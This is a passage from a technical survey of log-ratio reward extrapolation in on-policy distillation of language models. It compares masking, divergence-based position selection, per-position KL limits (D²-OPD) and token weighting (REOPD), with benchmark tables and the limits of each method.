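These runs also leave out the simplest version of the reward, a fixed stronger model over a fixed weaker one with no penalty for drifting. Heo and colleagues come closest, since their main reward is the log-ratio of a teacher to its own base model. However, they subtract the average reward at each position and add a condition that involves the ordinary teacher–student log-ratio, because a reward that does not change as the student changes gives training no natural stopping point. Direct-OPD uses a similar reward with a KL penalty. None of these experiments searches for text that makes two models disagree as much as possible. Such a search would show how bad the highest-scoring text is.

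Heo and colleagues' word counts show some of what the bare reward would favour. On maths problems, switching from the ordinary reward to theirs raised the score of "hence" by at least 1 nat in 57% of its occurrences and lowered the score of "perhaps" by at least 1 nat in 49%. Optimizing hard for such a reward might produce answers that sound more certain but aren't right more often. Loops could also return if the program summed the reward over whole answers. A loop of 1,000 tokens at 0.21 nats per token would earn 210 nats, while 100 tokens of good prose at 0.62 nats per token would earn 62.

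A token as rare as "NetMessage", which has a probability of three in a billion, would probably be slow to appear in training. Cui and colleagues' students wrote at most about two million tokens per round in the collapsed setting. Even if the token had that probability at every position, it would appear only about once in 160 rounds, and training lasted 100. A token with a probability of one in a thousand, like "maybe" in the three-answer example, could appear about 2,000 times in every round. So if the bare reward produces adversarial text, the first signs are likely to be moderately rare words that look normal in a sample.

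## Which limits keep the ratio useful under optimization?

Developers can limit the damage from a log-ratio reward by restricting which tokens it scores, how far the policy may move, or how much any single log-ratio counts. In the invented question with three answers, the numerator model answers "maybe" once in 1,000 times, and extrapolation with a weight of 4 raises that share to 45%. A plausibility mask like the one in contrastive decoding reduces it to zero. If the policy's KL divergence from the numerator model may not exceed 0.1 nats, the weight can rise only to about 2.5, which gives "maybe" a share of 2.7%. Capping each log-ratio at 1 nat, with the weight kept at 4, gives it a share of 0.4%. All of these limits would suppress "maybe" just as much if it were the right answer.

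### Dropping positions where little changed

Direct-OPD rewards a large student at every position of its answers, using the log-ratio of a small model's token probabilities after and before tuning. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* that this reward does not account for how much probability the small models give the student's candidate tokens. Suppose tuning raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 at one position and from 0.00002 to 0.00004 at another. The log-ratio is 0.69 nats both times, so the student can receive equally large updates. At the second position, however, both small models gave almost all their probability to other tokens, so the doubling hardly changed what they would write.

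Their remedy ranks positions by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the tuned and untuned models. This divergence is the average of each model's KL divergence from the midpoint of the two distributions, and it never exceeds 0.69 nats. A small value guarantees that tuning changed little. At 0.0001 nats, for example, tuning cannot have changed the probability of any token or set of tokens by more than 1.4 percentage points. The program computes the divergence over the student's 16 most likely tokens, with all other tokens grouped as a seventeenth, then trains on the 10% of positions in each answer where the divergence is largest. The remaining positions receive neither the reward nor the KL penalty. The method needs no extra model runs because Direct-OPD already computes these probabilities.

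Zhao and colleagues tested two small pairs on four students with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On 93 competition problems newer than any of the students, selection raised average accuracy from 46.4% to 47.3%. It helped in seven of the eight combinations of pair and student and made no difference in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 1.5 points, but it covers only variation between problems, since each combination was trained only once.

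In further runs with Qwen3-1.7B, training on a random 10% of positions gave a peak accuracy of 51.2%, almost the same as training on all of them (51.3%), so most of the signal is redundant. Training on the 10% with the largest divergence gave 52.9%. Zhao and colleagues also trained separately on each of the three tenths with the lowest divergence. The student always ended up worse than it started, and it collapsed with the lowest two. Selection also helped more with the small pair whose overall divergence was lower. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from removing harmful positions.

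In ordinary Direct-OPD, useful positions dilute the harmful ones, which may be why selection improves the average by less than a point. The difference can grow late in training. With Qwen3-4B as the student, Direct-OPD on all positions had fallen below the initial student's accuracy by step 300, while the selective version had not.

The rule can drop a position even when its log-ratio is large. In one answer of 8,192 tokens, the largest log-ratio came where tuning had cut a token's probability from 12% to 0.002%, a change of almost 9 nats. The rule dropped that position because only 12% of the probability had moved. That change may have been a useful correction, so the rule probably removes some good signal along with the bad.

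### A separate distance limit at every position

A KL penalty usually has one coefficient for the whole batch, even in methods such as Direct-OPD that adapt it during training. Under the same coefficient, the policy can move a long way at positions with large log-ratios and hardly at all elsewhere. The chi-squared penalty in χPO discourages large departures more strongly but doesn't rule them out. *SAVOR* (2026) sets a limit for each batch by choosing the strongest teacher target within a fixed KL divergence. D²-OPD (Fang et al., November 2026) sets a limit for each position.

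At each position in the student's answer, D²-OPD does the following:

1. It takes the teacher's 16 likeliest tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
2. It gives each token v a score d(v) that combines two log-ratios, teacher over the checkpoint it was trained from and teacher over initial student.
3. It builds a target distribution by raising the teacher's probabilities for high-scoring tokens, within a fixed distance ε of the teacher.
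4. It trains the student towards that target.

With p as the rescaled teacher, the target is

$$\tilde{q}(v) \propto p(v)\,e^{\beta d(v)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\tilde{q} \,\|\, p) \le \varepsilon$$

The program uses the largest β that satisfies the limit, up to a maximum of 19 in the main experiments. With a single reference model, the extrapolation weight is 1 + β, so a β of 19 means a weight of 20. This is far above the 1.25 that Yang and colleagues recommended, which makes the hard limit more important.

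The two log-ratios in the second step often disagree. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 30% and 70%, its earlier checkpoint gave them 50% each, and the student gives them 10% and 90%. The log-ratio of teacher to checkpoint favours the second token, but the log-ratio of teacher to student favours the first. D²-OPD subtracts each log-ratio's average under the teacher, then gives more weight to the one with the smaller variance, because its reference model is closer to the teacher. In this example, the log-ratio with the checkpoint gets 72% of the weight, so the target moves towards the second token.

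The fourth step uses forward KL, the divergence of the target from the student, whereas ordinary on-policy distillation uses reverse KL. If a token has a probability of 0.5 under the teacher and 0.0002 under the student, reverse KL gives it an expected push of only 0.0016. With a target of 0.5, forward KL gives it a push equal to the target probability minus the student's, which is about 0.5, or about 300 times as strong.

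### How much a rare token can gain

Fang and colleagues prove that the distance limit also limits rare tokens. Let ρ be the teacher's combined probability for some group of tokens, and w the group's share in the target. Then

$$w \le \frac{\varepsilon + \log 2}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

The proof treats the group as one outcome and all other tokens as another. Merging outcomes in this way never increases a KL divergence, so

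$$\varepsilon \ge w \log\frac{w}{\rho} + (1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\rho} \ge w\log\frac{1}{\rho} - \log 2$$

The second inequality holds because w log w + (1−w) log(1−w) is never below −log 2, and the term it drops, (1−w) log(1/(1−ρ)), is never negative. Rearranging gives the result.

If ρ is 0.001 and ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.793/6.908, or about 11.5%. Solving the first inequality exactly gives a lower maximum:

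| Distance limit ε (nats) | Limit from the formula | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.5% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 22% |
| 4 | 68% | 67% |
| 16 | none | 100% |

Fixed-weight extrapolation offers no such guarantee, since a small average error can give rare tokens any share of the target. But the main experiments set a loose limit, with ε at 1 or 4. When ε is 1, a token the teacher uses once in 1,000 times could take 22% of the target. The limit also applies to each position separately, so the same setting allows a total divergence of 4,000 nats over a 4,000-token answer. Tokens like "NetMessage" get no share, but only because they would not be among the teacher's top 16.

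### What D²-OPD achieved

These are average accuracies in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023:

| Method | Qwen3-8B to 4B-Base | Qwen3-4B to 1.7B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B to 8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial student | 19.6 | 4.8 | 27.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 27.6 | 14.2 | 38.9 |
| Extrapolation at a fixed weight of 1.25 | 32.1 | 20.0 | 33.8 |
| Direct-OPD | 34.1 | 18.3 | 44.5 |
| D²-OPD | 47.2 | 22.3 | 46.3 |
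| Teacher | 77.8 | 34.7 | 78.4 |

The middle pair is the one that collapsed in the experiments by Cui and colleagues. D²-OPD did well on it without a warm-up, although a warm-up followed by ordinary distillation came close at 20.8% and did better on both AIME exams. The third pair has no public checkpoint from before the teacher's post-training, so the initial student was the only reference. Extrapolation helped the students catch up faster, but they all stayed well below their teachers, so these results don't show that it can take a student past its teacher.

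Each figure comes from one training run, and the runs are noisy. Extrapolation at a weight of 1 is the same method as ordinary distillation, but with the first pair it scored 26.1% and the separate distillation run scored 27.6%. D²-OPD's lead of almost 20 points over distillation with that pair is far larger than this 1.5-point difference, but its lead of under 2 points over Direct-OPD with the third pair could be noise.

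Fang and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time, using the first pair:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 47.2 |
| Reverse KL instead of forward KL | 44.4 |
| Initial student as the only reference | 45.1 |
| Teacher's checkpoint as the only reference | 44.3 |
| No hard distance limit | 43.3 |
| No hard limit and almost no cap on β | 42.7 |
| No extrapolation | 34.2 |

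Extrapolation contributed the most, at 13 points, while the hard limit contributed about 4. The version without either limit still beat every rival method, whereas ordinary extrapolation at a weight of only 2 scored 23.3%. This is surprising because the version without limits has a target that puts nearly all the probability on whichever of the teacher's 16 most likely tokens has the highest combined score, which should fail if many of those scores are badly wrong. Every version in the table draws its targets from those 16 tokens, and that restriction may already remove the worst errors, much as a plausibility mask does.

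The best distance limit is also unclear. With the third pair, accuracy rose steadily from 43.2% at an ε of 1 nat to 48.5% at 16 nats. A limit of 16 nats lets the target put all its probability on a token to which the teacher assigns a probability of about one in nine million. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't determine the right distance.

Extrapolation tends to lengthen answers. Yang and colleagues suggested that this is because implicit rewards are biased towards length, while Fang and colleagues propose that extrapolation amplifies overrated rare tokens that prolong or repeat the reasoning. In Fang and colleagues' tests, fixed-weight extrapolation generally produced much longer answers than D²-OPD, which also extrapolates. This is some evidence against the simpler idea that extrapolation just continues a trend towards longer answers that began in the teacher's own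 training. But the cause is still uncertain, because Direct-OPD's answers also stayed fairly short without a hard limit, and nobody counted which tokens had gained probability.

### Reducing the weight of individual log-ratios

*Residual Advantage* (2026) notes that because log-ratios are unbounded, tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability can have a disproportionate effect in ordinary distillation. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) proves that training with reverse KL is stable when the log-ratios are bounded. It also found that turning off gradient clipping, which caps the size of each whole update, harmed reverse KL the most. But clipping keeps the proportions within the update the same, so one huge log-ratio can still determine its direction.

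Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, adjust the weight token by token. They leave the ordinary distillation reward alone and change only the part that extrapolation adds. With teacher p, student π and reference model q, each token earns

$$\log\frac{p(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)} + \gamma\,w_t \log\frac{p(y_t)}{q(y_t)}$$

The token weight w is close to 1 where student and teacher give the token nearly the same probability, and it falls quickly as they diverge:

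$$w_t = \exp\left(-\frac{e^{x} - x - 1}{0.007}\right), \qquad x = \log\frac{p(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}$$

A gap of 0.05 nats leaves 83% of the extra reward, a gap of 0.1 leaves 48%, and a gap of 0.3 leaves less than 0.1%. The student therefore has to catch up with the teacher on a token before training pushes it past the teacher. The other factor, γ, limits the extra reward across the whole batch. It rises when the token weights leave most of the extra reward and falls when the remaining log-ratios are large. It cannot exceed 1, so the total weight on the log-ratio never exceeds 2.

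Sun and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the student and copies of it trained by reinforcement learning on maths or code as teachers. They compared REOPD with several fixed weights (accuracies in percent):

| Task | Distillation | Fixed weight 1.25 | Best fixed weight | REOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, one teacher | 46.28 | 47.47 | 47.47 (at 1.25) | 47.66 |
| Code, one teacher | 62.55 | 61.72 | 63.60 (at 1.5) | 63.45 |
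| Maths, two teachers | 46.43 | 46.98 | 46.98 (at 1.25 and 1.75) | 47.01 |
| Code, two teachers | 61.99 | 62.90 | 62.90 (at 1.25) | 63.32 |

REOPD's margins over the best fixed weight are +0.19, −0.15, +0.03 and +0.42 points. The +0.03 margin is one extra correct answer out of 3,840. Differences this small could easily come from random sampling, so the results support only the claim that REOPD does about as well as a tuned fixed weight. REOPD still saves developers from training a model at each candidate weight, although it has settings of its own.

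A fixed weight that worked in one experiment is evidently a poor guide to the next. For code with a single teacher, Sun and colleagues found that the best fixed weight was 1.5, although Yang and colleagues, using the same student and similar data, had found that training could become unstable at that value. At 1.25, Yang and colleagues had reported a gain on code, but Sun and colleagues found a loss. Fang, Zhong and colleagues found that 1.25 helped in four teacher–student pairs but lowered accuracy from 50.7% to 44.4% with a MiMo model as teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as student.

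REOPD's token weights matter much more when extrapolation is strong than when it is mild. In an ablation, removing them lowered accuracy on maths from 47.7% to 43.4%. By the end of the maths run, γ had reached its maximum and the average weight on the log-ratio was 1.85. At a fixed γ of 0.25, adding the token weights raised accuracy only from 47.47% to 47.66%. The token weights apparently make strong extrapolation safe, but not much more useful than mild extrapolation.

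Instability may have sources other than extreme log-ratios. In *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute it to random noise. Most programs score only the one token that the student sampled at each position, so the reward depends partly on chance. Extrapolation adds a term whose variance grows with (λ − 1)², where λ is the weight, so raising λ from 1.25 to 1.5 quadruples the variance. This variance persists even when the student matches the teacher. Limits on large log-ratios also reduce this noise, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Li and colleagues avoid the noise by training the student's internal states to move past the teacher's. Their students had higher average scores than those trained with log-ratio extrapolation in all four model pairs.

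Another way to discount a log-ratio is to check its sign against a third model. Fang, Zhong and colleagues use the teacher to check the student's log-ratio to its own base. When they removed this check, answers shrank over training from about 1,750 tokens to six. All 10,560 test answers were wrong, and none was longer than 13 tokens. They show that the unchecked reward pushes the student away from its base model, and each change this causes earns more reward in the next round. They clipped every update in this run, but keeping the steps small was not enough to prevent the collapse.

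### Errors that the limits let through

| Limit | What it holds back | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility mask | Tokens that the numerator model finds improbable | Loops and other bad text made of probable tokens |
| Selection by divergence | Positions where tuning changed little | Large changes for the worse |
| Hard KL limit | Large departures from the teacher at any one position | The teacher's own mistakes, and many moderate departures |
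| Weights based on agreement | Extrapolation where student and teacher differ | Mistakes that student and teacher share |

All four limits reduce reliance on log-ratios that are likely to be wrong because the probabilities behind them are tiny, the models barely differ, or the text is far from what the teacher would write. But they only compare probabilities, which don't show which model prefers better text. Jensen–Shannon divergence, for example, is the same whichever model comes first. If someone accidentally swapped the tuned and untuned checkpoints, Zhao and colleagues' rule would select the same positions in a given answer, and every reward there would have the wrong sign.

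Their examples include a smaller error of this kind, in which a student described the number 6 as odd. Tuning had raised the small model's probability for "odd" by 41 percentage points at that position. The change was large, so the rule kept it and rewarded the mistake. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that their token weights can't identify wrong answers on which student and teacher agree.

Copying a teacher's sensible preferences can also make a student less accurate. Suppose a student starts half its solutions with algebra and half with geometry, and gets 20% of the algebra solutions and 60% of the geometry solutions right, for an overall accuracy of 40%. A teacher that is good at algebra starts with it 80% of the time. If the student copies this preference without getting better at algebra, its accuracy falls to 28%. Neither a mask nor a distance limit would prevent this, because both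 openings are common under both models, the log-ratios are only +0.47 and −0.92 nats, and the student ends up at zero distance from the teacher. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves more generally that if the teacher tends to prefer tokens from which the student is less likely to succeed, any sufficiently small step towards the teacher lowers both the divergence and the student's expected reward.

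Catching such errors takes information from outside the scoring models. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, use a program that checks answers to decide when the student should follow the teacher's predictions. With answers of about 1,000 tokens, this beat ordinary distillation by 2.9 points. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) also checks the teacher's own answers, then decides for each problem whether to use the teacher's signal or only the checker's. Where no program can check the answers, a reward model trained on people's preferences can supply the information instead, as in the reward distillation that Fisch and colleagues proposed for preference training.

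Even crude outside information can help. The masking that Cui and colleagues used only requires knowing whether an answer ran to the length limit, so it works without an answer key.
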